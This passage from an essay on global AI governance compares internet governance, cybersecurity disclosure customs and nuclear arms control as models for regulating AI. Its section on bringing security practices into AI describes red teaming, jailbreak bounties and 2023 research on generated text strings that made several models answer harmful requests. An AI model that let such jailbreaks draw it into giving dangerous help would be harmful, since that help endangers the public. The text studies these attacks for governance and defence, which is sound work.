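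Gasser and Almeida's bottom layer is technical, covering algorithms and data. Here they wanted standards for responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness, together with rules on how developers collect and manage data. The middle layer contains ethical principles for every kind of AI, drawn from human rights and from professional bodies such as the engineers' association IEEE. If an insurer's program charges a group more because of gender or age, people can use these principles to judge the result, whatever method the program used. The top layer is social and legal, where governments create institutions and assign responsibility. Their example was a proposed agency that would define AI, certify systems and let researchers experiment in controlled settings without strict liability.

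They expected the layers to develop at different speeds. Standards and principles could come first, and national laws could follow once the applications had matured. They suggested that a global multistakeholder committee might look after shared principles and emerging norms.

The model is a useful checklist, but its layers are much less separate than those of a network, where an email program needs no changes when its user switches from a cable to a radio connection. Fairness appears in the bottom layer as a standard for algorithms and in the middle layer as an ethical principle. If an insurer has to stop charging women more, its engineers may need to change the data, the program and the way they test both.

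*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) is closer to Benkler's approach because it sorts the parts of the AI industry into layers, rather than the kinds of rule.

| Layered model | Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benkler, for the internet | Cables, routers and other hardware | Software and protocols | Content and what people do online |
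| Gasser and Almeida, for AI | Algorithms and data | Ethical principles | Laws and institutions |
| Sabbah and Uziel, for AI | Chips, data centres and cloud computing | Models, software and protocols | Applications and their uses |

Their version shows that the analogy is weakest at the middle layer. On the internet, this layer consists mostly of open standards that no company owns. In AI, a few companies own the models that dominate it, and some of them also run data centres in the layer below and sell applications in the layer above. A body that governs only one layer therefore sees only part of what these companies do.

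### The regime complex

Political scientists call a set of norms, rules and procedures for one international issue a regime. In 2004 Kal Raustiala and David Victor gave the name "regime complex" to a group of regimes that cover the same issue, with none ranking above the others. They studied the rules on plant genetic material. One treaty gave countries rights over the plants within their borders, trade rules required countries to protect the rights of plant breeders, and an agricultural treaty set up sharing for certain crops. A government that disliked the rules in one forum could push for different ones in another.

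Nye applied the term to cyberspace ten years later. He drew a map on which technical standards and domain names form a fairly coherent regime, surrounded by looser arrangements for cybercrime, copyright, radio spectrum, espionage and the conduct of states. The dispute over whether the UN or ICANN should run the internet then looked badly framed, because neither ran most of what was on the map. Nye was also cautious about self-government. The economist Elinor Ostrom had shown that communities can manage a shared resource without a state, but the conditions she linked to success are weak in much of cyberspace, because it has too many users and they understand too little about how it will change.

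Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) addressed this question for AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drawing on the history of other international regimes, including trade, where one organisation dominates. A central body can have more political weight, avoid duplicated work and spare small countries the expense of attending many forums. But it may be slow to change, so a bad design can hold back the whole field. It also has to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many accept. They concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. For the time being, they recommended watching whether the existing institutions were organising themselves.

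This answer was cautious, especially as Luke Kemp had earlier joined a call for specialised central agencies. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues have since taken a firmer position in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), arguing that only networked and distributed cooperation can keep pace with AI.

A gap in a regime complex matters more for some harms than for others. If ten countries have ten different copyright rules for AI, companies face extra costs. But if nine of them restrict a model that helps people make weapons and the tenth lets anyone download it, the nine get very little protection. Distributed governance will therefore probably work for copyright, but probably not for the dangerous model unless the network can get the tenth country to restrict it too.

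### Mueller's case against "AI governance"

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) goes further than the defenders of networks and denies that AI needs a governance regime of its own, concluding that AI governance "is just digital governance". He argues that AI consists of computing devices, networks, data and software, and has progressed as they have. Researchers already saw in the 1940s that computers might automate intelligent tasks, and Mueller argues that every problem now blamed on AI appeared earlier in the history of computing and the internet. In his view, it is therefore unclear what a rule for "AI" would apply to. To enforce one, governments would need control over chips, data, cloud services and software in general, which would concentrate a great deal of power and threaten free expression and competition.

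He is right that "AI" is too broad a category for many rules, since it covers spam filters and chess programs as well as chatbots. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and peace, similarly criticizes attempts to govern AI as a whole, but concludes instead that governments should coordinate at the few points where their national systems conflict.

Advocates of rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, can also accept much of what Mueller says about the label. In 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued for such rules because dangerous abilities can appear in these models unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the models can spread quickly. Such rules cover a small number of systems that officials can identify by the computing power used to train them or by their test results. California's law on frontier AI applies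 mainly to the developers of such models. A US executive order of June 2026 told agencies to set a capability threshold using classified tests.

Mueller's point about shared origins is a weak argument against rules this narrow. Aeroplanes and lawnmowers both have engines, but only aeroplanes need air traffic control. The age of a problem is also a weak argument against them. People have always found flaws in software, but a model that finds them cheaply and in large numbers could overwhelm the programmers who fix them. Mueller's institute, the Internet Governance Project, concedes in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) that the ability of Anthropic's model Claude to find such flaws creates real risks.

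The institute's better objection is about who would apply the rules. Under the June order, developers can voluntarily give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The institute fears that security agencies will come to treat AI as a weapon, as the American government did with encryption, which it spent decades trying to keep from civilians. This is a good reason to have a civilian body review models using published criteria, but a weaker reason to have no review.

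It also argues against a global pause. Anthropic wrote on 4 June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and promised research on the systems this would require. The institute replied that every major government and company would have to comply, that each would gain by cheating, that inspections would expose their secrets, and that nobody could force a powerful state to obey. It had learned this from its own attempt to set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, when it knew what to build but struggled to get rival states to commit to it.

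These are serious difficulties for a pause, because a developer that breaks one may get ahead, whereas a network that abandons a common standard loses compatibility with other networks and hurts itself. But the argument does not apply to rules that a single government can enforce on companies within its territory, such as duties to test models and report accidents. The institute's remark that humans are still around three years after the first call for a pause is even weaker, because the survival of humans so far is little evidence about the risks of systems more capable than those of 2023.

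Mueller admits that his own tradition has no ready alternative. He told Hendrix that private multistakeholder institutions do not seem able to impose hard regulation, that states cannot agree among themselves, and that he doesn't know where a solution will come from.

### Who can afford to take part

Critics of multistakeholder bodies say that open participation mainly helps those who can afford to take part. The Working Group on Internet Governance reported in 2005 that cost, distance and closed procedures kept many developing countries, small firms and civil society groups away from international meetings. A large company can pay several engineers to follow a standard for years, while a consumer group may have one volunteer. Resnick himself worked for the chip company Qualcomm when he wrote his guide to consensus. Mueller largely accepts the criticism. He calls it naive to think that more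 participation makes everything better, because specialists and businesses with money at stake are the ones who can spare the time.

He replies that state-based institutions suffer from the same imbalances, and that states themselves cause many of the problems. Defenders can add that good procedure helps. Under the IETF's rules, a company gains nothing by sending a hundred employees to repeat an argument the group has already answered, and the separate queues at NETmundial stopped any one group from filling the speaking time.

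The comparison with states is only partly convincing. A poor country has the same single vote in a UN agency as the United States, and in Dubai such votes helped to defeat the richer countries. Procedure also helps less when one side has most of the relevant knowledge. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, notes that large AI companies have much of the best expertise as well as inside knowledge of their data and models. Outsiders at the IETF can read a draft standard and find its faults, but outsiders who suspect a fault in a private model may be unable to inspect it.

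### AI institutions in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have followed the internet model most closely where they need their products to work together. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation, whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They plan to develop shared tools and standards for AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own. At a workshop described in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, called the internet and AI "different beasts" but also saw promise in protocols between agents. The foundation is narrower than the IETF, where anyone can object, because it is a group of companies.

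The UN has adopted the language of the multistakeholder model more than its methods. It has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Sabbah and Uziel complain that it calls for multistakeholder governance of AI without explaining what that means in practice. In December 2025 it also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026). The forum is an annual meeting that grew out of the 2005 working group's proposals. It lets all groups talk but makes no binding decisions. DENIC's review for April to June 2026 reports a concern that separate meetings for governments could slowly turn the forum into an intergovernmental body.

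The United States, which once insisted that governments should not run ICANN, now prefers smaller groups for AI. Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 with eight partner countries, aims to secure the supply of chips and the minerals they require. Sabbah and Uziel, who work for the government of Israel, one of the partners, welcome it as a fresh start for countries with similar values. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Trump administration rejects inclusive multilateral decisions on AI in favour of bilateral partnerships, which often include the developers. The G7 has also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for certain countries, which Chatham House expects to increase fears of a gap in capability and cybersecurity between countries with and without access.

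Countries outside these groups have few ways to influence them. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, argues that competing American, Chinese and UN models push states with limited capacity to pick a side when they might have shaped their own rules. An engineer from such a country can raise an objection at the IETF and expect an answer, but has no standing in a supply-chain pact her government has not joined.

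## Cybersecurity: disclosure of flaws and norms between states

One mistake in a popular program can expose millions of people. Security researchers and software companies have developed customs for reporting such flaws. Governments often prefer to exploit them, but have tried to agree on limits. AI governance writers borrowed from both groups, but used the reporting customs far more.

### How a flaw becomes public

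Suppose a researcher discovers that a payroll program lets any employee read everyone's salary. If she publishes at once, criminals can use the flaw before anyone fixes it. If she keeps quiet, the program's vendor may leave it unfixed until a criminal finds it too. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure reduces both risks. The researcher tells the vendor privately, and they agree on an embargo, a period when neither discusses the flaw publicly. The vendor writes a correction, or patch, and sends it to customers. The researcher then publishes the details, which lets other programmers learn from the mistake and earns her credit.

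The prospect of publication gives vendors a reason to fix flaws quickly. In the 1990s many vendors ignored private reports until researchers began publishing them. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days and then publishes even if there is no patch. Security specialists call a flaw that defenders don't yet know about a zero-day, because they have had no days to prepare.

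An embargo becomes harder to keep as more people need to know. In 2017 Project Zero told chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. Chipmakers, cloud companies and operating system developers worked on fixes for months before outsiders noticed odd changes in the public code of the Linux operating system. The companies had to announce the flaws several days early, in January 2018. Intel had not warned the US government, whose officials learned of the flaws from the news.

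Some vendors also pay people who report flaws privately. Netscape offered such a "bug bounty" for its web browser in 1995. In red teaming, an organisation asks experts to attack its systems, within limits that prevent lasting damage, to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

### Bringing these practices into AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presented the results of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and of further research. The workshop brought together specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. The report's 26 authors included Dafoe and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later headed Anthropic. The report borrowed from other fields more openly than most early texts on AI governance, and one of its four main recommendations was to identify good practice in fields with more experience of dual-use problems,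 such as computer security, and import it where it fitted AI.

Brundage and colleagues also asked where disclosure practices from cybersecurity fit AI poorly. A vendor can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines. But if a sticker on a stop sign makes a model mistake it for a different sign, no single line is wrong, and retraining the model may make it less accurate elsewhere. They therefore asked what "patching" would mean for AI, whom the finder of a flaw should notify, and how much notice to give. They also asked whether people should presume that all AI systems are vulnerable, which would make private warnings pointless. They suggested that a government or charity might pay bounties for flaws in free software that has no vendor to pay them.

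Red teaming is the computer security practice that AI companies have adopted most widely. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to misuse it. That July, seven companies promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models and encourage others to report flaws. A red team in computer security mostly tries to break into a system, while one in AI often tries to get a model to produce dangerous help.

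Bounties for flaws in the models themselves came later. OpenAI's bounty programme, opened in April 2023, paid for ordinary software flaws but excluded "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to break its own rules. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many forbidden topics.

Coordinated disclosure has transferred less well to AI. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found a way to generate odd strings of text that made several companies' models answer harmful requests. They warned the companies before publishing, as security researchers do. The companies could block the published strings, but the method could produce more. A 90-day deadline works when the vendor knows how to fix the flaw and needs a reason to do it, but nobody had a complete fix for jailbreaks. Researchers who found flaws also lacked legal protection. Brundage and colleagues had noted that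 disclosure schemes often shield researchers from lawsuits, but in 2024 several hundred researchers were still asking AI companies not to suspend or sue people who tested their models in good faith.

Brundage and colleagues also proposed that AI researchers assess the risks of a result before publishing it. Security researchers often publish evidence that an attack is possible but not a working version. An AI laboratory can similarly choose to publish a vague description, an outline of the program, or a trained model with instructions. The more it publishes, the less skill others need to copy the result. The staged release of AI models later followed similar reasoning. Brundage and colleagues warned that companies might use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and they wanted anyone who withheld results to give reasons that others could evaluate.

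### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use different mathematics and are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had approached the government to "responsibly disclose recent discoveries" about cryptography in current use (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

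Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards.

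| Step | Ordinary disclosure | The weaknesses of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First outsider to know | The vendor | The US government |
| Timetable | Finder and vendor agree on it, often with a deadline | The companies consulted the government and announced no date for publishing details |
| Remedy | The vendor's patch | Every owner of an affected system replaces its cryptography |
| What the public learns | The details, usually after the patch | That weaknesses exist, but not which algorithms have them, how the companies found them or exactly when |

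Much of the difference arises because a cryptographic method has no vendor. It is a mathematical procedure that thousands of products share, so no company can repair it for everyone. Some infrastructure companies learned more than the public did. The head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said his company had been briefed but could not share all the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common methods. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible.

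Haste matters even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years a message must stay secret, $y$ the years until its owner changes the cryptography, and $z$ the years until an attacker can break the old method. Some messages will be readable while they still matter if

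$$x + y > z.$$

Suppose an attack becomes practical in six years and a company's messages must stay secret for three. If the company switches in five years, the switching time and the secrecy period add up to eight years, which is more than six, so some of its messages are exposed. If it switches in six months, they add up to three and a half years and the messages are safe. Medical records that must stay private for 20 years are exposed either way. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027, which protects short-lived secrets much better than long-lived ones.

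Telling a government first is a reasonable choice when there is no vendor, but the NSA also has an interest in reading other people's messages. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use, and it warned Microsoft only when it feared that someone had stolen the tool that exploited the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. In May, attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry program, which disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the patch. In 2026, however, the NSA issued a public warning, so it did not simply keep the discovery for itself.

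American critics have objected to a similar sequence of disclosure in China, where a law in force since 2021 requires companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The critics fear that the ministry passes these reports to Chinese intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI reported to their government voluntarily, but foreign users of the same cryptography have much the same reason to worry.

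Secrecy is also less useful if others are likely to make the same discovery. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders independently find about six per cent of a stockpile of secret software flaws within a year. Two companies have now found cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other, although they have not said whether these were the same ones. Their joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The likelihood of rediscovery supports a quick warning and suggests that the details will not stay secret for long.

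Outsiders cannot check the claim that there is no immediate threat. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported both the NSA's strong notice and a separate official statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two are compatible if attacks are weak now but likely to get stronger, which researchers expect, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The companies gave public reasons, as Brundage and colleagues requested, but not the evidence readers would need to evaluate them.

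### Nye's nuclear lessons

In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, Nye (2011) asked what governments could learn about computer attacks from the history of nuclear weapons, three years before he mapped the regime complex for cyberspace. He judged that cyber strategy was about as old as nuclear strategy had been in 1960, but that its ideas were only about as developed as those of nuclear strategy in 1950. AI governance writers who later drew on cyber scholarship therefore sometimes got nuclear ideas second hand.

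Nye began with the differences between cyber and nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but an intruder can leave code hidden in a power company's computers for years. A nuclear war might return a country to the Stone Age, while a big cyberattack might return it to the economy of the 1990s. Attackers can also do small amounts of damage, and criminals can rent the tools cheaply. About 90 per cent of American military telephone and internet traffic ran over civilian networks, so no government could treat the subject as purely military.

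He still saw parallels. In both fields attack seemed easier than defence, and leaders might hand decisions to machines because time was short. A missile gave about 30 minutes' warning, but a computer might have 300 milliseconds to block hostile code, so officials would need to set the rules in advance. Strategists in both fields also had little experience to test their theories on. When a general challenged the young Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven about war plans, Enthoven replied that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had.

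Nye's most useful lesson was about which agreements to seek first. The Baruch Plan tried to settle everything and failed. The superpowers' first formal success was the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which was easy to verify and partly an environmental measure. The next major agreement, in 1968, aimed to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Limits on the superpowers' own arsenals came later. Nye concluded that governments should start by cooperating against criminals and terrorists, whom they all have some reason to oppose, and leave espionage and preparations for war until later. He thought a general cyber treaty would be impossible to verify.

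Later events partly support him. A shared enemy made agreement between states easier but did not protect it from a wider conflict. In January 2022, after an American request, Russia arrested suspected members of REvil, a gang that extorted money by locking victims' computers. This cooperation collapsed when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime, but states still had no treaty on cyber weapons.

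Nye also became more doubtful about the nuclear comparison. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016), he argued that the comparison is misleading because nuclear deterrence aims to prevent every attack, which nobody expects in cyberspace. He thought states could still discourage attacks without knowing who was responsible. Good defences make an attack less rewarding, economic ties mean it also harms the attacker, and breaking norms can damage the attacker's reputation.

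### Norms without a treaty

In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. They should not knowingly let others use their territory for cyberattacks. They should also encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, which was already a custom among security researchers.

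That September, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to help its companies. They also endorsed the experts' report, as China-US Focus notes.

*Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018), by Borghard and Lonergan of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, gave four reasons why states had gone no further. One is that governments cannot measure one another's strength, because programs can be copied endlessly and many work against only one target. Another is that governments cannot predict the effects of cyber weapons well, since techniques change so fast that an agreement could be out of date before anyone signed it.

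Governments also cannot monitor compliance. Anyone can write hostile code almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and that access would show them how to attack those networks. The negotiators of 1946 faced the same trade-off. Satellites later eased it for missiles, but a spy who enters a network to check compliance looks just like one preparing an attack. Finally, enforcement is difficult because the victim has to identify the attacker, convince other governments and choose a proportionate response, perhaps long after the event. Borghard and Lonergan recommended more modest measures to build confidence and improve communication.

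Their argument is strongest against limits on possessing cyber weapons. Helene Pleil and colleagues concluded that states might instead define and punish harmful uses, according to Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*. Experience with export controls supports the case against possession limits. In 2013 the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates such controls, added some hacking tools to their list. Security researchers complained that the rules could stop them from reporting flaws to vendors abroad, and the countries later added exemptions. Brundage and colleagues cited Wassenaar's difficulties as a warning for AI.

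The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* replies that nuclear verification once looked hopeless too. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test in 1949, but better sensors led to treaties only when negotiators designed agreements around what those sensors could detect. That is good advice for cyber agreements, but it helps only with acts that leave a trace outside the country responsible. A nuclear test or an attack on a foreign power grid leaves such a trace, but writing the program for that attack may leave none.

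Part of the disagreement is about what "cyber" and "arms control" mean. The European Leadership Network's *Cyber arms control* (2020) quotes the broad aims that Schelling and Halperin gave arms control and argues that the answer depends on these definitions. Schelling counted unspoken restraint as arms control, so the 2015 norms would qualify if states observed them.

Writers on AI governance drew on both the case for cyber norms and the doubts about them. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe wrote that norms can arise without explicit consent but tend to be crude. In a footnote, he cited a 2017 article by Nye in favour of cyber norms, then Borghard and Lonergan as a warning that some technologies may be much harder to control by agreement. He did not discuss which of their four obstacles also apply to AI. He also recommended a reading list by Zwetsloot (2018), who expected AI governance to involve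 actors and obstacles similar to those in cyber governance.

### Which norms states kept

| Commitment made in 2015 | What happened | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Do not damage critical infrastructure | Russian military hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers that December | The damage, though proving who caused it takes time |
| Do not knowingly let others attack from your territory | Criminal gangs went on operating from Russia | The attacks, but not what the government knew |
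| Do not attack emergency response teams | Few known violations | Some attacks, but not whether the norm prevented others |
| Do not steal trade secrets for companies | Chinese theft seemed to fall, but American officials later said it had resumed | Some thefts, but seldom their purpose |
| Encourage responsible reporting of flaws | Many governments set up reporting schemes, and some kept flaws for their own use | The reports, but not the flaws that governments kept |

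The clearest failures involve infrastructure. Russia denied the attack, but it could also argue that the norms were meant for peacetime and that it was already in conflict with Ukraine. That defence does not cover NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017. It spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers over these attacks in 2020, which illustrates Borghard and Lonergan's point about delay. All UN members, including Russia, endorsed the norms again in 2021, so a government's support for a norm is poor evidence that it will comply.

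The agreement on trade secrets looked like a success at first. China-US Focus reported that private security firms and officials had seen less commercial theft by China in the year after the summit, but that nobody knew how much of the decline had happened before the summit. China was also reorganising its armed forces at the time, which may have reduced the number of attacks or merely moved them to more careful units.

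When attacks are easy to hide, a lack of proven violations is weak evidence that states are following a norm. Suppose victims detect one theft in five and can prove who was responsible in half of those cases, so the chance of proving responsibility for any one theft is one in ten. A state that commits ten independent thefts has a 35 per cent chance ($0.9^{10}$) that nobody proves any of them. Attacks on power grids are harder to hide because everyone notices the blackouts. Even if investigators can prove responsibility only half the time, a state that attacks ten grids has about a one-in-a-thousand chance ($0.5^{10}$) of escaping blame for all of them.

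Rules for software are therefore easier to check when they cover acts with visible effects. If someone broke a ban on using an AI model to disable hospitals, investigators would at least know when to start looking, as with the infrastructure norm. A ban on keeping a model capable of this would be harder to check, like a ban on storing hostile code, because someone could hide a copy on a few disks. Even a visible act may not reveal what else a government is doing. Foreign governments can see Americans replacing their cryptography after the discoveries of 2026, but not whether the NSA is meanwhile using the weaknesses to read foreign governments' messages.

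## Is AI enough like a nuclear weapon for arms control to apply?

States have signed many treaties on nuclear weapons but none on cyber weapons, and AI has something in common with both. A trained model is a computer file, so people can copy and hide it like hostile code. But training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use huge amounts of electricity, and inspectors could look for these sites as they look for uranium plants. Whether arms control can work for AI depends largely on which of these facts matters more.

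### What researchers take from nuclear history

For her review of 43 works, Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English texts that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", and added more from their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded any that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

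She sorted the 43 works by the problem they address:

- **Early development.** These authors study how people first tried to control nuclear technology in the 1940s.
- **International security.** These authors use nuclear strategy to analyse rivalry over AI. One model of a technology race, for example, suggests that safety research can increase risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.
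- **International institutions and agreements.** One proposal would adapt the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to make them. It would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits.
- **Domestic safety rules.** These authors look at nuclear power stations, whose operators have to show in advance that certain risks are below a set level.

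The "nuclear analogy" is therefore several analogies. Even if AI differs from a bomb in every way that matters for deterrence, it could still be similar enough to a nuclear power station for the same insurance rules to make sense.

Hatz also noticed that early studies often looked at the 1940s, while later ones more often drew on the treaties and agencies that followed. She suggested that AI may be changing faster than researchers can find the right precedent for it. The shift is only approximate, since some authors were already writing about strategy and arms control in 2017 and 2019.

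Her main finding is that the analogy is useful in three ways, none of which require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a rivalry precisely. It helps them avoid policies that failed before, or that would fail for AI because AI is different. And it makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

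A collection of works that draw lessons from nuclear history can show that people use the analogy in these ways, but it is poor evidence that the analogy is worth using. A researcher who studied nuclear history and found nothing relevant to AI would probably not have written a paper about it. The exclusion rules also removed works that rejected the comparison without examining a nuclear case in detail. The sample still includes some critics, especially among the works on institutions.

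The analogy is also hard to refute if even a difference between the two technologies counts as a useful lesson. Someone could learn that software is hard to inspect by looking at software, without studying nuclear history. A fairer test would compare predictions about AI drawn from nuclear history with predictions drawn from aviation or the internet. The nuclear predictions would not always be more accurate. In 2011, the nuclear comparison led Shulman and Armstrong to expect, wrongly, that AI research would need little recognisable equipment.

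### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI proposed that the most advanced AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Many of the works in Hatz's review discuss this model, but most of them also stress its limits. Critics point out that AI is useful across the whole economy, that companies lead its development, that it spreads as software, and that no event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger.

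Of these points, the one about companies is the weakest objection to inspection. IAEA inspectors already visit commercial nuclear plants, and states accepted this despite fears of industrial espionage. The point matters more in negotiations, because governments may depend on companies to tell them what a treaty should cover.

AI has had no Hiroshima, which is a more serious problem because governments rarely accept intrusive inspection to prevent a harm they consider speculative. But a disaster doesn't guarantee agreement, since the Baruch Plan failed within 18 months of the bombing. A disaster isn't always necessary either. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had used one there, though memories of the Cuban Missile Crisis may have helped.

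The IAEA gained its strongest powers after outsiders discovered, following the Gulf War of 1991, how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Baker (2023) reviewed the agency's record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, based on research he did mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. Under agreements that began in the early 1970s, inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments declared. They missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which ran in buildings next to declared ones, and secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. Negotiators had left this gap partly because they assumed that national intelligence agencies would find any secret plant and report it.

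After Iraq, the agency began to use powers it already had, and in 1997 it approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it let inspectors visit many more places and take samples there. Baker found no known major failure under the new system, and no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since North Korea withdrew first. But Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under the Additional Protocol, so the system's good record comes from very few tests.

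Like the IAEA, an AI agency would have to find undeclared sites. The IAEA's history suggests that an AI agency could start weak and improve, but that it might improve only after a government had nearly succeeded in cheating. That may be too late if even a short lead in AI is decisive.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

The remaining objections are that AI has too many uses and is too hard to observe. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed a general theory of such problems in 2023. They observed that almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have limited many weapons. Under an arms control agreement, each side has to see enough to detect cheating without learning secrets that would help it attack or compete. In their theory, two properties of a technology determine how hard this is.

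Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions come from different production processes, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly one version can be converted into the other. If the uses are hard to tell apart, satellite images are not enough, and inspectors may have to go inside factories and laboratories.

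Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If integration is high, on-site inspectors learn about much more than the treaty covers. Inspectors looking for armed drones in a drone factory may learn how the country makes all its other drones, whereas inspectors at a uranium plant learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some of the technologies changed character over time, so the study had 29 cases.

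| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. States often reached agreements, but avoided inspections or restricted them. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached some agreements, with narrow limits or intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, modern drones and satellites after 1970. States reached almost no agreements. |

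The only agreement in the worst category is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Missiles and satellite launchers provide the best evidence for the theory, because their designs and launch sites diverged around 1970. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the United States demanded inspections, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s both countries were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States no longer needed inspectors to tell them apart, and the two governments agreed on limits.

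Satellites became harder to classify during the same years. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also be used to destroy one. Armed forces and companies were also using satellites for far more purposes, so inspections would have exposed more secrets. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In one round, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, so bad relations alone cannot explain why the satellite talks made so little progress at the time.

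The full set of cases is less convincing than these two histories. Vaynman and Volpe already knew how the negotiations had ended when they scored the technologies, and they had to judge which features mattered most in each case. A published scoring guide makes their judgements easier to check, but knowing the outcomes could still have influenced them.

They expect AI to fall into the worst category and to present "insurmountable challenges". A military AI system might differ from a civilian one only in its code or training, and a government that let inspectors examine these might expose many other systems. They suggest that states limit harmful behaviour instead, although states would then respond only after someone has done damage.

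This forecast extends the theory beyond its evidence, because AI was not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe were studying limits on weapons themselves, so they excluded anything that can serve only as a component of a weapon. That rule excludes microprocessors, which are the subject of the main argument that arms control could work for AI.

### Chips and uranium

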